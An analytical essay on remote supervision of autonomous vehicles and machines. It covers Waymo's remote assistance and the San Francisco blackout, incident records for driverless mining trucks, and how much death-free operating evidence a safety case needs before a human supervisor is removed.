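### What Waymo's 70 agents can and cannot tell

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, a supervision ratio of about 43 cars per agent. The ratio would be somewhat lower if it counted only cars on the road.

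The number of agents does not show how often the cars need help. The fleet was giving about 400,000 rides a week, so 70 agents working without pause would have had about 106 seconds per ride, enough for one long request or ten short ones. The time they actually spent per ride could be far lower, since a sensible company keeps some agents free.

Markey asked how often remote staff step in, and all seven companies refused to disclose it. Waymo called the information a trade secret and argued that the raw number would be misleading, because its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent answers. The second point is fair, but Waymo could have published how many requests made a car wait.

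Motional, another of the seven, reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. This is good evidence that engineers can remove a common cause of calls. But without the total number of interactions, nobody outside the company can tell how much less help its cars need.

Waymo's February figures are also becoming outdated. By August it was operating in 15 American cities, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

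### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But sometimes a car first sent a request to a human agent to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer.

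According to the timeline Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission, the first signals failed around noon, but the cars had no notable problems for some hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to far exceed their usual volume and the agents fell behind. Waymo suspended rides at about 5:55 p.m. and worked to park the cars or call them back.

Waiting times often rise this suddenly, so a control room can seem to have enough staff until shortly before it fails. With four helpers and a load of two, calls that have to wait are held for an average of 1.5 minutes. That average rises to three minutes at a load of three and 15 minutes at a load of 3.8.

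Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without help. The car drove on by itself after more than 96 percent of these stops. Waymo notes that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this appears to be the number of stops, since far fewer cars were there. People had to retrieve cars at least 63 times. One ambulance was delayed 40 minutes, and Waymo cars obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation.

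In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, suspects that the system for sorting requests may have made the delays worse. According to Smith, some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which agents answered mattered. Freeing the car at the back of a jam achieves nothing until someone frees the one at the front. Smith presents this as speculation, but the same would happen with haul trucks on a single-lane ramp.

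Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. This reduces the load without new hires, and the cars handle more dark signals without human help.

### Do more sites smooth out the surges?

On an ordinary day, a company with machines on many sites can manage with fewer helpers by pooling them, because a storm in Nevada does not soften the ground in Texas. Ten sites with 40 machines and four helpers each need 40 helpers on duty. A single centre for all 400 machines would keep 20 helpers busy on average. With 26 on duty, about 14 percent of calls would wait, slightly fewer than with separate teams.

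If the storm then raises the load tenfold at one of the ten sites, the total load is enough to keep 38 helpers busy. A centre that had kept all 40 helpers would barely keep up, with most calls waiting a minute or two. A centre that had cut its staff to 26 would fall behind, and machines on the nine dry sites would also wait. Sharing helpers therefore protects against local surges only if the company gives up much of the saving in staff.

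The calculation also assumes that helpers know all ten sites equally well. If an unfamiliar site adds one minute to each call, the load rises to almost 27, and the 26 helpers cannot keep up even in good weather.

Waymo's agents work in a general pool serving all its cities, yet an outage in San Francisco alone overwhelmed them. The 829 cars in the affected area equaled more than a quarter of the fleet Waymo reported two months later. Contractors whose sites are close together would have the same problem.

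A bad software update can affect every site at once, however far apart they are. Companies can reduce this risk by updating one site first and waiting a few days before updating the others.

*Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems* (2024) cites an estimate that 19,072 remote operators working in shifts could support all driving in the United States, if each car needed five minutes of help every 397 hours. Americans drive 101 billion hours a year, so an average of about 11.5 million vehicles are on the road at any moment. If an emergency meant they all needed help at once, then even with every shift on duty, each operator would have about 600 vehicles to help, which would take about 50 hours at five minutes each.

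### When the helper is wrong

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) adds that five cars with human drivers also passed the bus and that nobody crashed.

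Markey's office asks whether a slow connection or an agent without an American driving licence played a part. Neither seems likely, because the car was standing still and the agent was in Michigan. The investigation has not yet established a cause.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their vehicles would reject dangerous advice. This car followed such advice, probably because it had requested help with something its software could not determine confidently. Software can check an answer against information it already has, such as whether a path is free of obstacles, but it has much less information to check against when the answer identifies an object.

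The 40 machines in the example make 960 calls a day, so even helpers who are right 99.9 percent of the time would give about one wrong answer a day. Most of these mistakes would do no harm, but a wrong answer about a worker in a trench could be fatal.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

In remote assistance, the helper at least has a question to answer. Someone who watches continuously has to notice trouble unprompted, and people are bad at this when trouble is rare. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in equal steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about 15 percent of the double steps in the first half hour and about a quarter after that.

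The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the wider problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. The person is left with the parts the designers could not automate, which are often the hardest, and loses the skills for them through lack of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which rarely needs human intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

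Bainbridge also noted that the first supervisors of an automated plant are usually its former operators, and that their successors will not have the same skills. The Bagdad mine now benefits from the experience of former truck drivers, who support its autonomous system. In 20 years, it may be hard to find anyone who has driven a loaded truck down a wet ramp.

Some skills last longer than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact, but the pilots had more trouble with mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Remote supervisors depend heavily on this kind of mental work.

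Over-trust differs from boredom in that it also affects busy people. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers flew a simple flight simulator while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They noticed about 33 percent of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82 percent when its reliability kept changing. People whose only task was to monitor the system detected its failures well, which is a good reason not to give a supervisor other work.

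A person who notices a problem still needs time to understand it. Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take back control from an automated car when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, with a median of 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 if they had been reading. In an earlier simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. A remote helper may need longer than these drivers, who were already sitting in the car, because the helper may be seeing the site for the first time that day.

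More encouragingly, *Introducing ROADS* (2025) found that remote operators could handle several simultaneous requests from vehicles at road works, within certain limits. But the participants were alert and rested, and real shifts can be long. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility requires a 10-minute break after every 75 minutes of work.

### When a supervisor adds little safety

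Suppose a supervisor checks ten screens in turn, for five seconds each. A danger on one site causes an injury ten seconds after its first visible sign, and the supervisor needs five seconds to understand the picture and stop the machine. To prevent the injury, the supervisor must be looking at the right screen at some point in the first five seconds, and the chance of that is only about 20 percent. If the supervisor also misses a quarter of what is on the screen, as Mackworth's volunteers did, the chance of preventing the injury falls to about 15 percent.

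A supervisor therefore adds little protection against fast dangers, such as a worker stepping behind a reversing machine, or when dust has covered the machine's camera and the supervisor has no other view. A safety case that counts on the supervisor in these situations overstates the protection, and the site needs automatic stops or an exclusion zone instead.

People are much more useful against slow dangers, such as water rising in an excavation. They can also phone the site, or learn from a colleague that a crew is about to enter the area. One attentive person may well protect ten machines from such dangers.

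### Sharing the work between person and robot

Some construction tasks allow a middle course, in which a person does the parts that need judgement and the robot does the parts that need precision. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Human-in-the-Loop Control Paradigm for Construction Robotics*, tested this with a two-armed robot that installed brackets on a mock façade in a laboratory. Ten people who had never used a virtual-reality headset to control a robot either steered the arms throughout or shared the work. In shared drilling, the person chose the spot, brought the drill close and withdrew it afterwards, while the robot aligned the drill and made the hole. The robot also did each task alone, following fixed rules. Each figure below comes from 100 attempts:

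| Task | Person steers throughout | Shared control | Robot alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling a hole | 53% | 82% | 96% |
| Placing a bracket | 4% | 81% | 97% |
| Fastening a screw | 3% | 68% | 93% |

The robot did best alone when conditions matched what it had been prepared for. Chen and colleagues then disturbed the drilling. With three-quarters of the target hidden, the robot's success rate fell to 33 percent when it worked alone, compared with 73 percent when a person shared control. With other objects moving around the workspace, the rates were 42 percent alone and 74 percent with shared control. Milder disturbances did not justify a helper. With a quarter of the target hidden, the robot succeeded in 91 percent of attempts alone and 81 percent with a person.

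If every hole were either undisturbed or three-quarters hidden, these numbers suggest that the robot would produce more good holes alone than with a helper when about 74 percent or more were undisturbed. Bringing in a person only for the hidden holes would be better still, at least if the robot could recognise them. Chen and colleagues did not test this kind of automatic switching, or one person helping several robots.

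Another drilling experiment varied which steps the person did. When the person only chose the target, 92 percent of attempts succeeded. The success rate fell to 88 percent when the person also did the rough approach, and to 72 percent when they did the fine alignment as well. Operators also found drilling less tiring when they shared control, rating its workload at 33 out of 100 on a standard questionnaire, compared with 62 when they steered throughout.

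The operators were beginners, so a trained crew would probably get better steering results. The test also counted a hole as a success even if it was in the wrong place. In normal conditions, the successful holes were off by an average of 15 millimetres with the robot alone and 23 with shared control, so a façade installer would probably have to redo many of them.

The delay between the operator's hand and the robot was 45 milliseconds, less than a third of Waymo's one-way delay. Steering from a distant control room would probably be harder than in this test, but choosing where to drill would be about as easy.

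## Accidents and near misses where people and autonomous machines share a site

Autonomous machines can hurt people who are still on the site, such as water-cart drivers, mechanics and the operators who load driverless trucks, but not the helpers who work remotely. Mines have the longest record of accidents and near misses, because companies began using driverless haul trucks commercially in 2008.

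Haight and Burgess-Limerick (2023), in *Automation Experience with a Global Perspective*, surveyed that record for NIOSH, the US workplace safety research institute. They visited ten mines in Australia, Chile, Sweden and the United States, interviewed staff and searched internationally for incident reports. They could get detailed reports only from Australia.

### Sixty-one incidents in Western Australia

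Western Australia's mining regulator publishes short summaries of the incidents that mines report to it. In those from January 2010 to May 2021, Haight and Burgess-Limerick found 61 that involved automated equipment, 53 with haul trucks and eight with drill rigs. The truck incidents divide roughly as follows:

| What happened | Truck incidents |
|---|---|
| Someone drove another vehicle into the truck's path | 18, of which 7 ended in a collision |
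| The truck lost its grip on a wet road | 10 |
| A mechanical or electrical part failed | 10 |
| A person was driving the truck manually | 3 |
| Smoke from a tyre, or a lightning strike | 2 |
| Other, including mode errors | About 10 |

In the largest group of incidents, a person drove a water cart, grader, dozer or light vehicle into the stretch of road that the control system had reserved for an autonomous truck. Vehicles in these areas carry a screen that shows each truck's reserved path, and in several cases the screen contributed to the incident. One driver was zooming out to find the path when the truck's headlights turned towards him. Another was looking away from the road at a screen mounted between the front seats, and the two vehicles stopped about four metres apart. A lighting tower blocked the view of a water-cart operator, who misread the truck's position on the screen and stopped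 three metres from the truck.

In January 2018 a light vehicle drove on through an intersection less than ten metres from a truck that had braked for it. The driver did not report the incident, and the mine found out from the truck's recordings. Haight and Burgess-Limerick think the driver probably trusted the truck to stop, and they point out that the same behaviour on a slippery road could kill someone. If the driver did trust the truck to stop, this is the same over-trust that affects supervisors, except that the driver is close enough for the truck to hit.

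Mines water their roads to keep dust down, but the autonomous trucks in two accidents could not detect that a road was wet. In July 2017, an empty truck was descending a curved ramp at 47 kilometres an hour when its rear wheels lost their grip. It slowed to 9 kilometres an hour, left its programmed path, braked hard and slid into the bank of earth at the roadside. Investigators found that there was probably too much water on the ramp and that the truck had operated as designed. In May 2018, another truck spun about 90 degrees as it slid from wet ground to dry, and rolled onto its side.

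In March 2019, in heavy rain at BHP's Jimblebar iron ore mine, an empty driverless truck slid into the path of a loaded one, also driverless. The trucks rely on people to set lower speed limits in the control system when it rains. BHP confirmed that it had not applied speed restrictions because the rain came so suddenly, according to the Australian trucking site Fully Loaded. The regulator ordered the mine to improve its controls.

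People also made mistakes when they entered instructions. In May 2018 someone incorrectly updated the boundary of a drill's work area, and the drill crossed a line of cones into an area where people were working. Workers called the control room, which stopped it about 15 metres from a manned drill. In what engineers call a mode error, a driver who was calibrating a truck from the cab in 2014 accidentally switched it to manual mode, and 15 seconds later it ran up the roadside bank.

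### The turn that existed only in the control system

The best-known collision occurred during a night shift at Jimblebar in August 2014. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes how it happened.

A control-room operator directed a driverless truck to turn right at an intersection and follow a loop that would bring it under an excavator's bucket. The intersection and loop existed in the control system, but nobody had marked the intersection on the ground or told drivers that trucks would use it. The driver of a water cart approaching from the opposite direction had a screen for following the truck's path but was not fully aware that the truck was about to turn across the road.

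The truck was travelling at about 40 kilometres an hour and detected the water cart in its path too late to avoid a collision. The cart's driver could not steer clear. The truck was significantly damaged, and the driver had minor injuries.

At that speed a truck covers 11 metres every second, so its sensors have little time to help prevent a collision once it has begun to turn in front of somebody. A sign at the intersection could have warned the driver much earlier. WorkSafe WA traced the missing markings to inadequate change management, the process a mine uses to check and announce changes to its roads, maps and software. After the collision, mines in the state also gained software that predicts where other vehicles are heading, so trucks can slow down sooner.

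### Collisions in which nothing broke

In October 2018 a driverless truck stopped on a ramp, and the control system set up a single lane for other trucks to pass. A worker climbed in and drove the stopped truck uphill. Its positioning equipment took a while to start broadcasting after the restart, so a passing driverless truck received no warning and hit it. The worker could not see the other truck approaching from behind, and nothing in the cab showed that the positioning equipment was not ready.

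Every component had worked as intended, just as when two trucks drove off while operators were boarding them. Haight and Burgess-Limerick conclude that listing the parts that might fail is not enough to identify the risks of such a system. They recommend also using methods that examine how people, software and machines affect one another, and involving the people who will do the work.

In May 2019, a semi-autonomous bulldozer and a manned excavator collided at the Wilpinjong coal mine in New South Wales. A trainee, working under instruction, was supervising three semi-autonomous bulldozers from a remote station. The bulldozers pushed rock forward in parallel slots and reversed to start again, while the excavator operator cleared loose rock from the pit wall behind them. Keeping the machines apart depended on a rule that manned machines should stay out of active slots, because no collision-avoidance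 system was operating to enforce it.

The excavator had been working behind a bank of rock. It reached the end of the bank and moved into an active slot while the trainee was looking into a problem with another dozer. The dozer in that slot reversed into the excavator, pushed it about 1.5 metres sideways against the pit wall and hit it several more times, because its controller was still driving it towards a programmed position. It stopped about 14 seconds after the first contact, when it had lost traction and the control system registered a fault. The excavator operator was unhurt.

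A driver in the cab does not guarantee a quicker stop. WorkSafe WA's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 214* describes a manned haul truck that pushed a light vehicle about 40 metres down a ramp. The truck driver stopped only when the people in the light vehicle called by radio.

### What happened when the drivers left

In January 2018, lightning struck an empty driverless truck on a ramp. A tyre exploded and damaged the engine and cab. The mine stopped its other driverless trucks and cleared everyone from within 400 metres, and nobody was hurt. The regulator's database lists this as a potentially serious occurrence, but Haight and Burgess-Limerick suggest it is better seen as a serious incident that automation avoided. At an underground mine, they heard about a rockfall that had destroyed a drill working by itself and would probably have killed an operator.

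Such cases show that automation can save lives, but they do not show how often. Pascoe, McGough and Jansz (2022), in *From truck driver awareness to obstacle detection*, compared 998 truck incidents at one Western Australian mine during its change from manned to driverless trucks, in the financial years 2014 to 2018. Haight and Burgess-Limerick identify the mine as Jimblebar. The researchers read each report in the mine's safety database and sorted the incidents by type and hazard:

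| | Manned trucks | Driverless trucks |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 566 | 432 |
| Incidents per million truck hours | 968 | 866 |
| Injuries | 136, to drivers | 3, to technicians |
| Contact with another machine | 135 | 33 |
| Failure to give way to another truck | 74 | 0 |
| Truck slid or left its lane | 20 | 190 |
| System detected a possible collision | No such category | 135 |

The overall rate was only about 11 percent lower for driverless trucks, but the totals imply a much larger difference in injuries, with about 233 per million hours for manned trucks and six for driverless ones. Many of the injured drivers had hurt their backs, necks or shoulders. Of the three technicians, one was injured while lifting a fuel hose, one while testing a truck, and one while reaching into a spinning lidar that appeared stationary.

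Excluding injuries, the driverless trucks had about 860 incidents per million hours, compared with 735 for manned trucks. They were not necessarily more dangerous, because the system flags possible collisions that a manned mine had no category for and probably also records small lane departures that a human driver would not report. The driverless trucks made contact with other machines about 70 percent less often per hour.

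The study's incident rates are also inconsistent. Pascoe and colleagues give an average of 921 incidents per million hours for the whole mine, but yearly rates of 589, 858, 724, 540 and 51. An average cannot be higher than all the figures that go into it, so either there is an error or the two calculations use different hours. McNinch, in *Machine Situational Awareness*, nevertheless cites the fall from about 590 to 51 to show the benefits of automation, as do Haight and Burgess-Limerick. It would be better not to rely on this fall of more than 90 percent until someone has reconciled the figures.

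Mining companies also report fewer collisions and near misses with driverless trucks. BHP reported in 2022 that Jimblebar, where it uses driverless trucks, had 75 percent fewer collision incidents than its mines without them. Rio Tinto reported about 0.27 near misses per million truck hours at its autonomous sites and 2.76 at its manned sites. Most of its autonomous sites are in Australia, so differences between countries may explain part of the gap. Incident rates at Jimblebar are about 350 times Rio Tinto's rate for manned trucks and 3,200 times its rate for driverless ones, which shows that companies differ widely in what they count.

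Haight and Burgess-Limerick judge that the risk of collision appears to be about ten times lower with driverless trucks. The evidence for a large reduction is fairly good because several measures are consistent, but the exact factor is uncertain. All these rates are per hour of truck operation, so they fall when drivers leave the trucks, even if the work becomes no safer for the person in the water cart.

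### What the incident records leave out

The regulator's database contains 18 cases across the whole state in more than 11 years in which somebody drove into a truck's path. Jimblebar alone recorded 135 possible collisions in five years. Many of these were probably minor, and mines do not have to report every incident. Under the state's code of practice, for example, they must report a truck that fails to stop on command, but a near miss with an oncoming vehicle is only "potentially reportable".

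Mines may also classify incidents in ways that hide them. When Pascoe and colleagues first searched the Jimblebar database for health and safety incidents, they could not find some they already knew about. A significant portion of the incidents involving driverless trucks were classified as "financial" instead, presumably because nobody had been in the truck. A manager who counted only safety incidents would have seen an improvement that was partly due to this classification.

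Staff at the mines told Haight and Burgess-Limerick about further problems. A software error had let a controller tip a load at a closed crusher. Trucks had reversed into obstacles because their object detection worked poorly in reverse. At one mine, an unescorted service vehicle without positioning equipment had crossed a driverless area.

Public information since 2022 is even more limited. WorkSafe Mines Safety's *Traffic management and vehicle interaction* (December 2025) describes recent collisions and rollovers in Western Australia but does not identify any of the vehicles as autonomous. In July 2026, a large truck reversed over a light vehicle at the Peak Downs coal mine in Queensland, killing one worker and leaving another with life-threatening injuries. Xinhua's *1 worker dead, 1 seriously injured after vehicle crushed at northeast Australian coal mine* (2026) does not say whether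 the truck had a driver, so the accident cannot be used as evidence for or against automation.

Most of the growth has taken place outside the places with the best incident records. Australia had 706 of the world's 1,070 autonomous haul trucks in 2022. *Autonomous vehicles may become mainstream in mines before they do on public roads* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports that the Chinese company CiDi alone now has more than 1,700 vehicles at about 30 quarries and coal mines, mostly in China. Haight and Burgess-Limerick searched 91,957 American incident reports from 2010 to 2020 and found none that involved automated mining equipment, but such equipment was rare in American mines at the time, so the result is little evidence about its safety.

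Nobody can therefore calculate a worldwide death rate for work around autonomous machines, or tell whether autonomous trucks slide more often than manned ones. The most useful missing figure is the number of hours people spend inside the machines' operating areas. A mine could use it to work out whether its remaining workers are safer than they were before automation.

### How mines keep people and machines apart

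The strictest exclusion zones are underground. Mines with semi-autonomous loaders usually keep all other vehicles and pedestrians out of the loaders' area, and Haight and Burgess-Limerick found no reports of injuries from these machines. However, staff have started machines while people were at another rock face inside the closed area. Closing an area also disrupts other work because people can't pass through it.

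Surface mines let some people into the area where driverless trucks operate, through controlled entrances. Each vehicle that enters normally carries equipment that broadcasts its position. The control system sets a protective zone around the vehicle and keeps the trucks out of it, and a screen in the cab shows where the trucks are going. A vehicle without the equipment must follow an escort vehicle that has it.

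A small mistake or breakdown can make any of these controls fail. In four recorded cases at Jimblebar, a vehicle became separated from its escort, and the trucks could then detect it only as an unidentified object. Light-vehicle drivers had to lock part of the pit in the control system to close it for an inspection, and trucks drove in when drivers forgot or did not press the button properly. In seven other cases, trucks reversed into heaps of material, which could happen when nobody had added a heap to the digital map.

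*Safe mobile autonomous mining in Western Australia* (Department of Mines and Petroleum, 2015), the state's code of practice, tells mines to separate autonomous machines from manned ones where possible, control access, consider separate roads for light vehicles, and use formal change management. Its list of risks includes failing to turn a "virtual intersection" into an actual one, as happened at Jimblebar in 2014.

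Haight and Burgess-Limerick criticise the code for paying too little attention to the people who use these systems. The code mentions human factors, such as responses to warnings, only as one item in a list of operating practices, and does not call for mines to involve the eventual users in acceptance tests. The incidents with in-cab screens support this criticism, because a screen that displays the right path can still be placed where a driver cannot look at it safely.

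The NSW Resources Regulator's *Principal hazard* (2025), a fact sheet from New South Wales, names five critical controls against collisions between autonomous and manned equipment:

- the design and construction of the areas where vehicles operate
- separation of people from vehicles and equipment
- proximity detection and collision avoidance
- autonomous systems that are fit for purpose
- effective isolation of machines and release of stored energy, with checks that both have worked

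At Wilpinjong, separation depended on a rule, and collision avoidance was not operating. The fact sheet tells mines to include these controls in their safety plans and says inspectors will assess them, but it does not set minimum distances or detection rates.

Separation is becoming harder in mines too. Early autonomous mines generally kept manned and driverless trucks apart, but newer ones often mix them. One mine with 82 trucks to convert decided that its haul routes were too complex for two separate fleets. At a new Australian coal mine, driverless trucks carry waste rock and manned trucks carry coal on the same main roads. Staff there said the greatest challenge was training everyone on site to work safely around the driverless trucks.

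### Why building sites find separation harder

Western Australia's code is written for mines that can plan their roads, control their entrances and train their workforces. A building contractor has much less control over all three. Several firms may work in the same space, delivery drivers arrive throughout the day, and new subcontractors join as the building progresses. Temporary roads often have to move when somebody digs a trench across them or stores materials on them.

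An exclusion zone that would hardly matter in a large pit might stop plumbers, scaffolders and surveyors from working on a small building site. A zone that extends 20 metres in every direction from an excavator covers about 1,260 square metres, or a quarter of a site measuring 50 by 100 metres.

Most people in a mine's driverless area are in vehicles, which can carry a screen and positioning equipment, but workers on building sites are usually on foot. A contractor can give them tags, as the crawler-carrier team in Japan did, but everyone then has to wear one and keep it charged.

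The area around an excavator, where dozers clear spilled rock while trucks come and go, is the part of a mine most like a building site. At Jimblebar, interactions with these clean-up machines were the hazard in three incidents with manned trucks and 66 with driverless ones. Automatic recording may account for much of the increase, but Pascoe and colleagues also found a new cause. The control system could switch a truck's lane from one side of the excavator to the other, and dozer operators who were not watching their screens were surprised to find a truck's route running through their work area.

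Contractors can still separate people and machines for part of a project. Taisei did so at the Nanma Dam, and a builder could close an area for earthmoving at night or before the other trades arrive. Separation becomes less practical once several trades need the same area every day.

Bedrock's excavators work without physical barriers, so they depend heavily on detecting people and stopping. They drive slowly, which is an advantage over a haul truck, but the bucket can move much faster. At ten revolutions a minute, a bucket ten metres from the centre of rotation travels at about 38 kilometres an hour, nearly as fast as the truck in the Jimblebar collision. The excavator therefore needs to check the whole area the bucket will cross before it swings, and keep checking for anyone who walks in.

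## What must be shown before supervision is reduced

Before a company removes the person who watches an excavator, it should show that the people near the machine will be at least as safe as before. The most direct evidence would be a long record of work without a death. Deaths are so rare per hour of work, even on dangerous sites, that a developer would need decades to build one, so most of the evidence has to come from other sources.

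### Sixty-five million hours

Suppose a machine causes deaths at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of working n hours without one is exp(−r·n). If r is high, a clean record would take remarkable luck. Statisticians take as the upper limit the rate at which that luck would have had a probability of only 5 percent:

exp(−r·n) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a death, a company can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3/n deaths per hour. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 hours a year, so 10 deaths a year per 100,000 workers would equal 5 per 100 million hours. Showing with the same confidence that the true rate is below that level would take 60 million hours without a death.

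The figures for American construction are close to those in this example. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) gives 3.3 deaths per 100,000 full-time workers across all jobs. Construction Dive reported from the same census that 1,034 people died in construction, a rate of 9.2. The rate for farmers comes from the bureau's *Rate and number of fatal work injuries in selected occupations*.

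| Group, United States, 2024 | Deaths per 100,000 full-time workers | Deaths per 100 million hours | Death-free hours needed to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All workers | 3.3 | 1.65 | 182 million |
| Construction | 9.2 | 4.6 | 65 million |
| Farmers, ranchers and other agricultural managers | 19.4 | 9.7 | 31 million |

A thousand haul trucks running around the clock could log 65 million hours in about seven and a half years, but a hundred excavators each working 2,000 hours a year would need about 325 years.

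A machine that caused deaths at a tenth of the construction rate would still have about a one in four chance of failing this test by causing at least one death in 65 million hours. After one death, the company would need about 103 million hours in total to support the same claim.

Excavator developers have far less experience than this. Bedrock trained its policy on tens of thousands of hours of field data and tested its machines under human supervision for a year. Even if 50,000 of those hours counted as autonomous work without a death, the upper limit on the death rate would be 6 per 100,000 hours, about 1,300 times the rate in construction. The excavators may be far safer than that, but 50,000 hours are too few to tell.

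### Worker-hours and machine-hours

The official rates measure deaths from all causes, including falls from roofs, per hour of human work. A developer counts hours of machine work, during which one machine can endanger several people or nobody.

If four people work near an excavator, each machine-hour contains four worker-hours. At the construction fatality rate, that means 18.4 deaths from all causes per 100 million machine-hours. If machines of this kind cause a tenth of those deaths, the excavator has to stay below 1.84 deaths per 100 million machine-hours. Showing that would take about 163 million machine-hours, two and a half times the original figure.

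A developer should record how many hours the excavator worked with someone in reach, and how many people were in reach. Hours that it worked alone behind a fence would not count towards this total.

### What can stand in for the missing hours

Companies can learn faster from events more common than deaths, such as near misses. If a site had 1,000 near misses for every death, 65,000 hours without a near miss would support the same claim as 65 million without a death. This assumes the ratio is the same for autonomous machines as for staffed ones, which is doubtful. A truck that brakes reliably keeps many dangerous moments from causing harm, but it may also make other drivers careless. Companies also have to agree on what counts as a near miss, and the mining figures show how much their counts can differ.

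Agri-Pulse's *Cal/OSHA’s plan for driverless tractors meets stiff pushback* reports that a California advisory committee found almost no injury data on autonomous tractors anywhere, largely because accident reports do not distinguish them from ordinary tractors. John Shutske, an engineering professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, was among the experts who called for machines to record near misses in a black box.

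Developers can also stage dangerous situations and add up the results:

rate of harm = Σ (times the situation occurs per hour × chance that the machine fails in it × chance that the failure injures someone)

If a dummy enters the bucket's path 300 times and the excavator stops every time, its failure rate in that test is probably below 1 percent. If real people come within reach once every 1,000 hours, the excavator would then hit someone less than once in 100,000 hours. A rate of once in 100,000 hours would still be more than 200 times the construction death rate if every hit were fatal. The estimate also covers only situations that the testers thought to stage, and it assumes that dummies behave like people. Simulated tests can add cases, but the reality gap also limits them.

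A separate safety function can reduce the rate much further. On a fenced site, this might be a switch that cuts the hydraulic power whenever someone opens the gate, whatever the digging software is doing. Engineers rate such functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. Performance level d, a common requirement for industrial robots, means one dangerous failure every 1 million to 10 million hours. If the switch is at the weaker end of that range and a mechanic tests it every 2,000 hours, a fault will go unnoticed for 1,000 hours on average, so the switch will be out of order about one time in 1,000 when someone opens the gate.

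If the switch and the excavator's own detector fail independently, the excavator hits someone about once in 100 million hours:

1/1,000 (someone within reach) × 1/100 (detector fails) × 1/1,000 (switch fails) = 1/100,000,000

The company can check these numbers with a few thousand hours of counting entries, 300 staged tests and regular inspections of the switch, instead of 163 million hours of digging. But the result depends heavily on the detector and the switch failing independently. A storm might cover the sensors with mud and flatten part of the fence, so that people walk in without opening the gate. If the switch gives no protection in one out of ten cases where the detector fails, the rate is about 100 times higher than if the failures were independent.

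A performance level describes only how reliably the control circuit works. Even a circuit in perfect order will not stop the machine for a kneeling worker whom the sensor does not detect. The draft of *Earth-moving machinery*, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that standards bodies voted on in 2024, sets out how to work out the level each safety control on these machines needs.

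Another approach is to make the machine too weak or slow to do serious harm. At two miles an hour, a 900-pound vineyard robot has about 160 joules of kinetic energy, while a 30-tonne excavator has about 12,000. But even a light robot can crush someone against a post. The 2025 standards for industrial robots therefore distinguish between a body part that the robot pushes aside and one that it clamps, and set limits on both force and pressure, according to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*. These limits assume that the dangerous part is the robot itself, so they offer little protection if it is holding a drill or a sheet of glass. The approach also doesn't suit excavators, because one weak enough to be harmless could not dig.

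### Putting the evidence into a safety case

A safety case shows how separate pieces of evidence support a decision. It begins with a claim narrow enough to check, for example that an excavator running a given software version on a given fenced site by day is no more dangerous to people without an observer than with one. The company then breaks this into smaller claims: the fence keeps people out, the machine stops for anyone who gets in, it detects when conditions are no longer permitted, and a stopped machine can wait safely for help. For each claim, the company lists the evidence and what would make it invalid.

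Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But safety cases can fail badly. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that had one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of those who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

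A company that wants to save a supervisor's wages has a motive to assume that its list of hazards is complete. It should pay someone outside the project to look for missing hazards and give that person the power to delay the supervisor's removal. After the supervisor leaves, any event that was ruled out in the safety case is evidence against the whole case, even if nobody was hurt.

### When old evidence stops counting

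Suppose an excavator has worked 40,000 hours in sand and 500 in clay without a dangerous fault. The combined record suggests a rate of less than one dangerous fault per 13,500 hours, but the clay hours alone support only a claim of less than one per 167 hours. The combined figure would apply to a clay site only if soil type did not affect the fault rate.

Software updates cause the same difficulty. A hundred excavators that each work 2,000 hours a year log about 16,700 hours a month, so if the developer updates them monthly and treats each version as a new machine, no version will accumulate more than that. Treating every version as new is probably too strict, because most updates leave most of the program unchanged, but engineers often cannot predict how retraining a large learned policy will affect its behaviour.

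Developers can preserve more evidence by keeping the parts separate. If the gate switch shares no software with the digging policy, its record remains valid after every policy update. The person detector's record also remains valid, as long as nobody retrains the detector and the machine does not start moving in ways that change what its sensors can see. After each update, the developer can repeat the staged tests and run the new version on a few closely watched machines before the rest receive it.

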